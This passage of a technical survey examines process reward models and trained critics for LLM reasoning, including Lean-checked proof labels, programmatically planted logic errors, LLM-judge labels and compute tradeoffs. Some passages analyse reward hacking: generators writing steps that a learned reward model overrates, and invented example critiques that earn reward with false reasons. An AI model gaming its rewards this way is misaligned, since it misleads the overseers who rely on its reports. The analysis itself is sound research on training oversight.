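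For MCTS, DeepSeek had the generator tag its reasoning steps. A value model, which estimates how promising a partial solution is, guided the search for answers. The team then trained both models on the results and planned to repeat the cycle. This failed partly because it is hard to train a value model precise enough to guide every step, so the generator could not keep improving through search. Cinquin and colleagues later had a similar difficulty with a PRM that was already trained.

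DeepSeek instead rewarded the model according to fixed rules. Programs checked final answers, ran code and verified the format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), whose account of the project must come from a later revision. DeepSeek used learned reward models only in the last stage, for general preferences, after the model had learned to reason. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not have access to the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, during reinforcement learning, so they cannot score its steps.

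A generator trained this way may learn to search without a separate scorer. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue that written solutions to hard problems leave out the exploration that produced them. Their example is a geometry problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad that can be solved in a few sentences, though only a handful of more than 600 contestants solved it. They report that models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 behave as if they search within a single long answer, trying ideas and abandoning some of them. Searching within an answer also makes steps harder to label, since a failed attempt may be a useful part of the search.

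DeepSeek's experience is strong evidence that a developer can train a capable reasoning model without step rewards. It is weaker evidence against step rewards in general, because the result may depend on how DeepSeek built its PRM and what it rewarded.

### Rewarding progress

Three months before DeepSeek's report, *Rewarding Progress* (2024), by Setlur and colleagues, proposed a different kind of step reward, based on how much a step changes the probability of reaching the right answer. Suppose the generator starts with a probability of 0.5. Restating the question leaves it at 0.5, setting up an equation raises it to 0.8, and solving the equation raises it to 1.

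| Step | Probability afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | 0.5 | 0 |
| Set up the equation | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Solve it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.3 | 0.5 |

If the reward were the sum of the probabilities, restating the question would add 0.5, and the generator could add more by restating it again. With progress as the reward, each repetition adds nothing, because the total is always the final probability minus the starting one.

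The researchers propose measuring progress with a prover, a model other than the generator. A prover that solves the problem from every starting point, or from none, would show no progress at any step. When the researchers trained verifiers to predict progress and used them to guide search, accuracy was more than 8% higher than with ORMs, and the search was 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

This answers one objection to step rewards, that they can favour useless steps. The risk DeepSeek reported remains, because a learned model still has to predict the progress, and a generator might learn to write steps whose progress the model overestimates.

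### Whether step labels are necessary in theory

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes doesn't require far more data than learning from step labels.

Their method starts with a fixed collection of solutions, each with only a total reward. It looks for a rule that assigns a reward to every step so that the step rewards add up to the known totals. Many rules might fit one solution, but fewer fit thousands of solutions that share some of their steps. The developer can then train a generator on the inferred step rewards. With high probability, the error in predicting a new generator's average reward is at most a constant times

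H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) ÷ |D|)

Here H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of reward rules considered, |D| is the number of solutions, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. If the number of steps doubles, a developer needs about eight times as many solutions to keep the bound the same. This growth is large, but much slower than the exponential growth earlier analyses had suggested.

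C measures how well the data cover what the new generator will do. It is the largest ratio of how often the new generator takes an action in some situation to how often that happened in the data. If something occurred in 1% of the data and the new generator does it 20% of the time, C is at least 20.

The result depends on comparing single steps instead of whole solutions. A new generator that is twice as likely to make each of ten particular choices is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely to produce the whole sequence. If different routes lead back to the same situations, as they do when a robot moves around a room, C can stay near 2. But a language model's situation usually includes all the text so far, so two solutions that diverge never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that C then essentially becomes the ratio for whole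 solutions. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is much weaker for language models, which are the models people most want to train.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward rule is among the candidates and that each total equals the sum of the true step rewards. If the step rewards are meant to show whether each step is valid, a right/wrong mark on the final answer breaks the second assumption, because a solution with a wrong step can still get full marks. The theorem therefore doesn't show that final answers can replace human judgements of reasoning.

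A second theorem, from Jia and colleagues, supports rewarding progress. They prove that when step rewards measure the change in expected success, the best generator under those rewards is also best under the original goal, whichever model is chosen to complete the solutions. They also prove, with one constructed example, that rewarding the chance of success after each step, as rollout labels do, can lead to a worse generator. Such rewards can still help in practice, as Shao and colleagues' gains show.

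The results on outcome data all concern a fixed collection of solutions. In reinforcement learning, the generator usually keeps writing new solutions, so what it learns from depends on its current abilities. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied this case and found that learning from outcomes alone can be efficient under suitable coverage conditions. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward after each step, it grows only with the square of that number. Step rewards can therefore have a very large advantage in theory, though a constructed problem can't show how often reasoning tasks have this structure.

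## Error labels from proof checkers, planted mistakes and final answers

In 2025 and 2026, several teams tried to produce step labels without human marking or rollouts.

### Checking proofs line by line

A mathematical proof usually has no final answer to compare with a reference, so rollouts can't label its steps. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) labels proofs with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line.

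The researchers started with about 17,800 theorems that other people had already stated in Lean. For each one, a model (usually Claude Sonnet 5) attempted a proof in numbered steps. Each step paired a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the line of Lean that carries it out. The model wrote the two together, so nobody had to translate a finished proof. The researchers gave it no feedback from Lean, because it would have used the feedback to repair the mistakes they wanted as training data.

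Lean then checked the lines. If they all passed, every sentence counted as correct. Otherwise, the sentence paired with the first failing line and every sentence after it counted as incorrect. The critic trains on only the sentences and their labels, not the Lean code.

A line can fail even though its sentence is sound. One theorem states that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. For example, 2 divides 6, and 3 divides 63. The model's attempt went as follows:

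1. Since d divides n, write n = dk.
2. The goal is now to show that 2^d − 1 divides 2^(dk) − 1.
3. In general, x − y divides x^m − y^m. With x = 2^d, y = 1 and m = k, this means that 2^d − 1 divides (2^d)^k − 1^k.
4. Since 1^k = 1 and (2^d)^k = 2^(dk), 2^d − 1 divides 2^(dk) − 1.
5. This is the goal.

The proof is correct, but Lean rejected the line of code for step 3 because it used a name for the general fact that the installed version of Lean's mathematics library didn't accept. Steps 3 to 5 would have been labeled incorrect as a result.

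To catch such cases, a second model call reads the error message and sorts the failures. If the problem is only syntax, the model may repair the line once. Otherwise it assigns one of ten error classes. Six are mathematical, such as a missing case or an unjustified assumption. The other four concern the Lean code, and the model put step 3 in the one for misapplied library theorems.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 judge 30 rejected steps from each of six classes without seeing the labels. In each of the four Lean classes, it considered 23 to 28 of the 30 steps sound, so the researchers dropped every proof whose first failure was in one of them. They kept the two largest mathematical classes, although the judge considered 13 of the 30 steps in each sound. They attribute this mostly to correct steps whose Lean lines failed for formal reasons and which the second model misclassified.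 Lean checks the line of code exactly, but the critic learns from the sentence beside it, so if the judge was right, many of the "errors" in the training data are not errors. The labels on accepted proofs look much more reliable, since the judge disputed only one of 52.

Some of the genuine errors are also too easy to spot. One theorem asks for a number n that exceeds any given bound and has a certain divisibility property. The model tried n = 1 and wrote in its fourth step that this was the weak point. The researchers had removed proofs whose failing step used phrases such as "invalid" or "does not follow", but this one remained. A critic could learn to look for such comments instead of checking the mathematics.

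### What the Lean labels taught a critic

The final dataset has 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them incorrect, with 152,005 labelled steps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before labelling each step. For a proof with an error, the reward was

0.7 × C × I + 0.3 × V

where C is the share of correct steps that the critic labels correct, I is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and V is 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 if not. Suppose steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are wrong and the critic flags only step 6. It gets 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. If it approves every step, it gets 0.

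The next table compares this critic with the same model before training, the same model trained on PRM800K, and a much larger general model. The scoring differs between rows, and for Hard2Verify and PRMBench it also differs from the scoring used for the earlier results.

| Test | Untrained | PRM800K | Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 held-out proofs from the same pipeline | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
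| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| Olympiad proofs graded by people | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| PRMBench, first error | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |

Critics trained on the Lean labels did better than those trained on the human labels in PRM800K on every test except ProcessBench. But PRM800K contains problems with short answers and the Lean dataset contains proofs, so this doesn't show that Lean labels steps better than people do. The researchers didn't train a critic on the same proofs with labels from a model judge, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from training on proofs.

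The critic was also only slightly useful for choosing among proofs. Given 16 attempted proofs for each olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

Training on the Lean labels barely improved the model's performance on ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this is mostly because the labels and the benchmark define errors differently. Their labels mark the first step that isn't justified, while ProcessBench's annotators counted a missing justification only if it affected the solution's validity. A critic that learned the stricter definition should flag errors earlier than the annotators did.

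One of their proofs shows how the definitions can diverge. Its fifth step claims that any n of the numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs whose product is a perfect square. The claim is true, and the step sketches a standard argument for it, but Lean rejected it and the step is labeled an unjustified assumption. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof. A critic that had trained for longer, partly on earlier versions of the data, flagged step 5.

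As that critic trained, the number of ProcessBench solutions in which it objected before the annotated error rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379. This fits the explanation, but the researchers haven't tested it directly, and the training data changed between the first two counts. Alternatively, the critic might have learned to reject sound steps because its training data included some that Lean had rejected. Someone would have to read the early objections to find out.

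### Planting errors with a logic program

CriticGPT's contractors planted bugs by hand. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) used a program to plant errors in chains of formal logic. The program builds each chain backwards from its conclusion using rule templates, while a symbolic prover confirms that each step follows. The program then corrupts one step and recalculates the later ones to be consistent with the mistake.

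For most kinds of error, the prover also checks that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. If it does follow, the program discards the example. Finally, the method turns the correct and corrupted chains into ordinary sentences.

One chain is about a gloomy baker called Monkey Buns. Under one rule, he is cheerful if exactly one of "he makes animal-shaped pastries" and "baking brings him joy" is true. He isn't cheerful, so the two statements are either both true or both false. The correct chain establishes that he makes the pastries, then concludes that baking brings him joy. The corrupted chain reaches that conclusion without establishing that he makes the pastries.

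Both chains end with the same correct conclusion, that he never took over the family bakery. A check of the final answer would pass the corrupted chain, but the label marks where the mistake was planted.

Chi and Wang used templates to generate 20,000 training examples with eleven types of error. More than half confuse "and", "or" and "exactly one of". Others apply a rule backwards, argue in a circle or repeat a step. The templates don't cover factual mistakes or misread questions, and Chi and Wang acknowledge that the templates may miss many of the errors models make in open-ended reasoning.

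In tests on seven logic benchmarks, PRMs trained on this data chose among eight solutions to each problem. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the PRM's choices were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for majority voting and 61.0% for a publicly available Qwen model adapted to mathematics.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the PRM reached 59.1%. The study reports 57.4% for majority voting, but its voting scores on the seven benchmarks average 60.9%. One of those scores is also impossible, because it exceeds the share of problems for which any of the eight solutions was correct. It is therefore unclear whether the PRM beat voting.

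The training transferred poorly to mathematics. It raised the Llama model's ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2, but Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 31.5.

The planted errors can also be used to test existing models. On 100 chains, Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first error only 82.5% of the time. For GPT-5, the figures were 86.6% and 57.5%. Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error is harder than classifying steps. But some gap is unavoidable, because to find the first error, a model has to classify every step up to and including it correctly. If Gemini's mistakes were independent and the first error was in step 5, it would find the error 0.941^5 = 74% of the time.

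### Giving a judge the answer

Few questions in law or history have a formal version that a prover could check. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters write up to 16 solutions to each of 5,750 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, health, history and chemistry. They then gave a Llama model with 70 billion parameters the reference answers and had it look for the first bad step in each solution.

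The instructions adapted PRM800K's three labels. A step counted as bad if it was wrong, irrelevant or hard to verify, or if it led to a dead end. The judge found a bad step in 47,163 of 84,098 solutions.

The researchers checked 90 solutions by hand. They agreed with 83% of the judge's approvals and 70% of its objections, and estimated that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. They compared this with an 80% estimate for PRM800K from an online discussion of that dataset.

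Removing both the answer and the label definitions from the judge's instructions cut agreement on the approved solutions from 83% to 7%, because the judge then objected to almost everything. The test doesn't show how much the answer alone mattered, since both were removed at once.

A judge that knows the answer can tell that a solution went wrong without understanding why, and may then blame the wrong step.

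Zeng and colleagues also had the larger model rewrite correct steps to contain errors, but adding 73,829 of these to the training data gave no significant improvement. Unlike Chi and Wang, they had no prover to confirm that the rewritten steps were wrong, but the study doesn't establish whether this is why the added data didn't significantly help.

VersaPRM is a process reward model (PRM) trained first on PRM800K and then on labels from an LLM judge. On law questions, weighted voting with VersaPRM was 7.9 points more accurate than majority voting, compared with a gain of 1.3 points with one of Qwen's mathematics PRMs. Training on a mixture of subjects also worked better than training on the same amount of mathematics, and was slightly better even for mathematics questions.

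These are good results for choosing answers outside mathematics, but the main experiments didn't measure whether VersaPRM points to the right step.

### Inferring the step from the final answer

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a model to score every step, using the same final-answer labels as an outcome reward model (ORM). The method relies on the principle that a solution is correct only if all its steps are.

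After each step *t*, the model estimates pₜ, the probability that the solution so far contains an error. Training needs a single prediction to compare with the mark on the final answer, so the method combines the estimates:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weight wₜ is proportional to e^(pₜ/α), and the weights add up to 1. Steps that look more suspicious therefore count for more, and a smaller α strengthens this effect. If the three steps of the faulty fraction solution get estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, P is 0.87 with α = 0.2, close to the highest estimate, and 0.52 with α = 1, closer to the average of 0.37.

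The weighted sum gives every step some influence. Using only the highest estimate would follow the principle more directly, but when the researchers tried this, the process reward model (PRM) turned into an outcome reward model (ORM), with useful estimates only at the last step. The whole solution is available at that point, so the model doesn't need to judge the earlier steps.

Correct opening steps also occur in solutions that reach the right answer, where training lowers their error estimates. The highest estimates are therefore left mostly on steps that occur mainly in wrong solutions. The researchers prove that, if α is small enough, the true error labels are the unique best fit to the marks. The proof assumes a limit on how much more often a correct opening occurs in wrong solutions than in right ones. It also assumes that the mark shows whether the solution contains an error, which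 a final answer doesn't always do.

The researchers trained the model on Math-Shepherd's solutions but discarded the rollout labels. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench. The same model scored 27.8 with Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and 30.8 with labels from OmegaPRM's search. One mark per solution worked better than many rollouts per step and took far less compute. The researchers chose α using ProcessBench's MATH problems, which may have raised the method's score slightly. The method scored only 19.9 on the olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. They acknowledge that it still trails PRMs trained on human labels.

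Another experiment used the human labels in PRM800K but kept only whether each solution contained an error. With α = 0.2, a PRM trained on these solution-level labels did almost as well as one trained on all the step labels. This suggests that the unreliability of final answers may be a bigger problem than the lack of error locations. But people had to read the steps to produce the more reliable labels.

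### Adding some step labels back

The method in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* combines final answers with a fifth of PRM800K. It also allows for solutions that correct their own mistakes. For each step, the model estimates bₜ, the probability that the step breaks valid reasoning, and rₜ, the probability that it repairs invalid reasoning. The probability that the reasoning is valid after step *t* is

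vₜ = vₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁)rₜ

If the probability is 0.95 and the next step has b = 0.8 and r = 0.1, the probability falls to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.195. If the step after that flags the mistake and has b = 0.1 and r = 0.7, the probability rises to 0.74. Each value depends on the one before, so marking the final answer right or wrong also changes the estimates for earlier steps.

The researchers trained versions with each kind of label removed.

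| Training labels | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| Final answers only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.8 |

Removing the step labels made almost no difference to best-of-N results but lowered the ProcessBench score by 9.6 points. More final-answer labels didn't make up for this, since raising their number from one to nine for every step-labelled solution hardly changed the score. This is good evidence that step labels matter for locating errors, even when they barely affect the choice of an answer.

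Human labels also expose faulty solutions that reach the right answer, which may explain some of the 9.6-point gap, so the comparison doesn't show that the error locations themselves made the difference. The final-answer labels were also better than usual, because a 72-billion-parameter reward model helped filter out doubtful examples.

### Label sources compared

The table shows whether making the labels requires a reference answer, and the subjects in which researchers have tested each source.

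| Label source | What certifies the label | Reference answer | Main source of error | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marking | A person who reads the steps | Helpful, not essential | Oversights and different ideas of what counts as an error | Mainly mathematics |
| Tampering | The person who inserted the bug | Not needed | Planted bugs differ from natural ones | Short programs |
| Rollouts | A check of where the continuations end | Needed, or tests for code | Correct steps that fail and wrong steps that recover | Mathematics, short programs |
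| Proof checker | Lean, with a model that sorts the failures | Not needed, but the theorem must be stated in Lean | Sound sentences paired with faulty Lean code | Mathematical proofs |
| Errors planted by a program | A symbolic prover and checks on the chain's structure | Not needed, because the program builds the problem | A narrow range of artificial errors | Formal logic put into prose |
| Model judge with the answer | Another language model | Needed | The judge's own mistakes | 14 subjects, multiple choice |
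| Final answers alone | A check of the final answer | Needed | Right answers reached by wrong steps | Mathematics |
| Final answers and some step labels | The answer check and human markers | Needed for the answer marks | Errors from both sources | Mathematics |

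## Critics that reason before they give a verdict

Most PRMs trained on these labels read a step and immediately output a number. They do the same small amount of computation on easy and hard steps, and someone who doubts the number has no reasoning to check. A reasoning critic writes out its checks before giving a verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls these two stages "think" and "judge".

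### A verdict as the next word

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to judge whole solutions in two ways. In the simpler one, the model reads a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next word. In the other, the model checks the solution step by step in writing before it reaches that question. Different attempts at the same check can reach different conclusions, so the researchers sampled 32 and averaged the scores:

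score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₃₂) ÷ 32

The simpler version did about as well as an ordinary ORM or slightly better, while the version with written checks did clearly better. So most of the gain came from the written checks, not from turning the score into a word.

In one problem, Carol spends four hours writing a song, two recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of her time spent editing. The solution divides 90 minutes by the total of 7.5 hours and answers 12%. An ordinary verifier gave this solution a score of 0.84. The reasoning critic wrote that the editing time should be 1.5 hours, which makes the share 20%, and gave the solution an average score of 0.25.

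The critics trained only on grade-school problems, but the written checks helped more on harder ones. When choosing among solutions, the reasoning critic beat the ordinary verifier by 0.5 points on elementary mathematics and by 3.5 points on abstract algebra.

The researchers trained the critic on written checks from Gemini 1.0 Pro, keeping only those that ended in the right verdict. Because a guess passes this filter half the time, they also showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote the checks. This made mistakes easier to find and significantly improved the critic, which never saw the reference solution.

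### ThinkPRM and its 1,000 training examples

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, started from models that already reasoned at length before answering. Simply instructing these models to check a solution often failed. Some repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and others solved the problem instead of judging the solution. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave no usable verdict in over half of cases.

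To create training data, the researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K and label each step. They kept a check only if all its labels matched the human labels and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which contained about 8,100 step labels. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on them took an hour and a half on one GPU.

After ThinkPRM finishes a check, the program adds the question "Is the solution correct?" The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", as in Saunders and colleagues' work. The step labels in the check affect this score only because they are in the model's context when it answers.

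On the two olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench, training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 from 72.8 to 87.3 and from 67.8 to 85.7. These figures appear to measure only whether the model approved or rejected the whole solution, so they aren't comparable with scores for naming the first wrong step. The untrained model reached 77.7 and 76.6 when it was asked to look for the first wrong step, so better instructions alone achieved part of the improvement.

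The researchers also trained an ordinary PRM from the same model on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM scored higher on ProcessBench with roughly 1% as many labels. It also led by 8 points on 86 physics questions and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems, or about seven and nine more correct answers. Neither model had trained on those subjects. So few labels were probably enough because the model could already reason about mathematics and mainly had to learn to check in an orderly way and then stop.

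Khalifa and colleagues tried two ways of making ThinkPRM check more thoroughly. The first was to sample several independent checks and average their scores. When the smallest ThinkPRM guided a beam search on 100 MATH problems, averaging four checks per score instead of using one raised accuracy by more than five points. In a separate best-of-N test with the 14-billion-parameter version, eight checks were hardly better than four. The second way was to add a phrase such as "Let me double check" and have the model continue the same check. For the same number of tokens, independent checks did about as well as continued ones or slightly better. A model that continues its own check may repeat an early mistake, and the researchers noticed that once ThinkPRM had rejected one step, it became more likely to reject later ones.

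### GenPRM and checking by running code

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, did without human step labels. They sampled solutions to MATH's 7,500 training problems and ran 32 to 128 rollouts from each step, using the most on problems the generator seldom solved. With that many rollouts, hard labels would accept many wrong steps, so the researchers compared success rates before and after each step:

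progress = success rate after the step ÷ success rate before it

They labelled a step correct if this ratio was at least 0.8. If the success rate falls from 0.75 to 0.70, the ratio is 0.93 and the step is labelled correct. If it falls to 0.30, the ratio is 0.40 and the step is labelled incorrect, even though nearly a third of the rollouts still succeed. Using this rule instead of hard labels raised the 7-billion-parameter critic's ProcessBench score from 73.2 to 75.2.

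QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis of each step and a short program to test it. The researchers ran the program and added its output to the text. If the output contradicted the analysis, QwQ-32B usually revised its work until the two agreed. The researchers discarded any solution in which QwQ-32B's judgment of a step differed from the judgment based on rollouts, which removed about half and left 23,000 examples. Producing this small training set took far more computation than its size suggests.

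GenPRM works through a solution in the same way, then scores each step by the probability it assigns to "Yes" after the analysis and the program's output. When it checks a step several times, it averages the scores and accepts the step if the average is at least 0.5. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 average 0.47, so GenPRM rejects the step despite one high score.

| GenPRM size | GSM8K, 1 check | GSM8K, 8 checks | Omni-MATH, 1 check | Omni-MATH, 8 checks | ProcessBench overall, 1 check | ProcessBench overall, 8 checks |
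|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 52.8 | 51.3 | 54.5 | 62.5 | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| 7B | 78.7 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 76.8 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| 32B | 83.1 | 85.1 | 72.8 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 82.6 |

Extra checks helped much more on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, where the smallest model got slightly worse. Averaging the checks cancels mistakes that vary from one check to the next, but not a mistake the critic makes every time.

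A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data but giving its verdicts without reasoning scored 60.0, about 15 points below GenPRM's score with a single check. Most of the benefit came from the written analysis. With eight checks, a version that only wrote analyses scored 78.8, and one that only wrote and ran code scored 69.6.

### What to reward in a critique

ThinkPRM and GenPRM learned by imitating checks that had passed a filter. Critics can also be trained with reinforcement learning, as CriticGPT was, using human ratings. A program can instead compute the reward from the step the critic names, from its overall verdict, or from whether the generator can use the critique to repair the answer. Each of these three methods can reward a critique whose explanation is false. The critiques below are invented examples about the faulty fraction solution, which fails to multiply the 7 by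 2 in step 3.

| The reward is for | A critique that could earn it | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the first wrong step | "Step 3 is wrong because 2 × 3x is 5x." | The step is right, but the reason is false |
| Reaching the right verdict | "Step 1 is wrong because the denominator is 3x + 7, so the solution is incorrect." | The error is in step 3 |
| Repairing the answer | "Step 1 is wrong. Start again and substitute your answer to check it." | Step 1 is fine, but the generator may find 14 anyway |

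The reward for the critic trained on Lean combined step labels with the overall verdict. Rewarding correct step labels makes lucky guesses rarer. In a ten-step solution with one error, a random guess finds the wrong step a tenth of the time, while a guess at the verdict is right half the time. Khalifa and colleagues compared the two criteria as filters for training data. They trained one PRM on 65,000 checks whose step labels were all correct, and another on 128,000 checks filtered only by whether the final verdict matched the known answer. The first did substantially better with about half the data.

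Even so, they acknowledge that some checks with bad reasoning may have passed the stricter filter. The filter is least effective on solutions with no errors, because a critic that approves every step passes it whatever reasons the critic gives. GenPRM's programs offer some protection, because running code would expose the false claim about 2 × 3x, but only if the code tests the right claim, which the filter doesn't check.

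A critic's verdict may also not follow from its reasoning. In the ThinkPRM study, the reasoning from one of the untrained models raised doubts about several steps of a geometry solution and described one as "a bit hand-wavy", but the model then accepted the incorrect solution.

### Rewarding repairs

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic trained with rewards for feedback that leads to a successful repair. The critic reads a programming problem and a program, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A generator that doesn't change during training revises the program, and the critic gets a reward of 1 if the new version passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Both models started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

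Few critiques lead to a successful repair, so the researchers began with imitation. They had the model write critiques with the test results in view, then trained it to write the same critiques without them. In the reinforcement learning stage, they sampled several critiques of the same program and compared their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one of four critiques leads to a passing program, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful critique gets an advantage of 1.7 and the others get −0.6. If all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

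The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. The generator solved 7.9% of them without a critic. The last column is an F1 score for telling passing programs from failing ones.

| Critic | Solved after one revision | Programs fixed | Programs spoiled | Right/wrong F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 61.2 |
| After imitation | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 68.6 |
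| After reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 69.1 |

Reinforcement learning made the critic's advice much more useful but barely improved its ability to tell right programs from wrong ones. The generator also rewrote more of its code after the trained critic's comments than after its own. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that the critic recommends major changes when a program needs them. It could also mean that some critiques prompt the generator to try again without identifying the fault. Xie and colleagues never scored the critiques' reasons, so their results can't separate these explanations. The training penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits how strange the critiques can become, but it doesn't test whether they are true.

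The trained critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger generator, from 20.6% to 23.0% on CodeContests. On another set of programming problems, though, GPT-4o scored 35.4% with the untrained critic's advice and only 33.4% with the trained critic's. These results are encouraging but mixed evidence that a weaker critic can help a stronger generator.

A critic can give useful advice without being rewarded for repairs. GenPRM was trained only to judge steps, but when two generators used its analyses to revise their solutions, their average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 45.7% to 49.8%. For people to rely on a critique, though, its reasons have to be true, and none of these automatic rewards checks that directly. The people who rated CriticGPT's critiques could check the reasons because they had a description of the planted bug.

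### Strong general models as critics

If a strong general model already checks answers well, training a specialised critic may be unnecessary. The title of a paper from October 2026 by Deng, Liu and colleagues, *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, seems to make that claim, but the paper is about a different question. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers asked whether the router's behaviour shows which steps are unreliable. Their score for a step is

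confidence = M + H − D

where M is the average share of the router's probability that goes to the chosen experts, H is the same average for the start of the step, and D is how much that share varies within the step. They scale each quantity to run from 0 to 1 within a solution. Some step therefore always comes out lowest, even in a flawless solution, so the score can't show by itself whether there is an error.

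The researchers had models restart their solutions from the lowest-scoring step. When the initial solution was wrong, this step was the best place to restart 58.3% of the time, compared with 51.1% for a randomly chosen step. They then used a 30-billion-parameter MoE's scores to train a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Revisions guided by this PRM raised one generator's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 61.0% to 64.3%, compared with 62.9% for the next-best PRM they tested.

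In this method, the strong model supplies labels for a specialised PRM instead of replacing it. Deng and colleagues report no written critiques and no comparison with a general model instructed to find errors, so their results don't show that specialised critics are unnecessary.

On ProcessBench, o1-mini scored 87.9 without training as a critic, while the largest GenPRM scored 82.6 with eight checks. Claude Fable 5.1 also beat the small critic trained on Lean labels in every test. Training can still make up for lower general ability. Zhang and colleagues found that small Gemma models trained as critics did better than the more capable Gemini 1.0 Pro without such training.

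A strong general model is therefore the first thing to try when accuracy matters most. A small trained critic makes more sense when there are too many answers to check with a large model. The comparisons with o1-mini and Claude Fable 5.1 do not show whether training those models as critics would improve them.

### More answers or longer checks

Comparing methods only by the number of solutions they need understates how much computation reasoning critics use. On MATH, Zhang and colleagues' critic needed 5 solutions to reach the accuracy an ordinary verifier reached with 32, or 6.4 times fewer, but it wrote 32 checks for each solution, 160 in total.

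Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared reasoning critics with majority voting at equal compute. If the same model writes both solutions and checks, the cost, measured in solutions, is

S × (1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks of each, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their trained critic's checks could be twice as long as a solution, so λ was 2. Eight solutions with 32 checks each therefore cost 8 × (1 + 64) = 520, the same as majority voting among 520 solutions.

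With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, majority voting did better at low budgets, and the critic needed eight times as much compute to match it. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so only the critic benefited from a larger budget. The critic eventually beat the best voting result by 3.8%, but needed 128 times as much compute to do so. The test had 128 problems, so the gain was at most about five problems. Singhi and colleagues found the same general pattern on science questions and with other models, including one that reasons at length.

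The critic helped most on hard problems, where the relative improvement over voting reached 30%, probably because it can pick out a correct answer too rare to win a vote.

Even when there is enough compute for checking, most of any increase should go to new solutions. The best number of solutions and the best number of checks per solution each grow as a power of the compute budget, and Singhi and colleagues estimate that the exponent for solutions is 1.5 to 2 times the exponent for checks. A budget increase that doubles the checks per solution should therefore roughly triple or quadruple the number of solutions.

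These results may underestimate critics. The study picked the solution with the highest average score, but Zhang and colleagues got better results from weighted voting than from plain voting. The study also used a critic as large as the generator. Compute per token is roughly proportional to model size, so a 1.5-billion-parameter critic, if accurate enough, could check a 32-billion-parameter generator's solutions with about a twentieth of the compute per token.

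Majority voting also needs answers that a program can match and count, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It doesn't work for proofs or essays, because two correct ones will almost never be identical.

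## Whether critics keep up as tasks get harder

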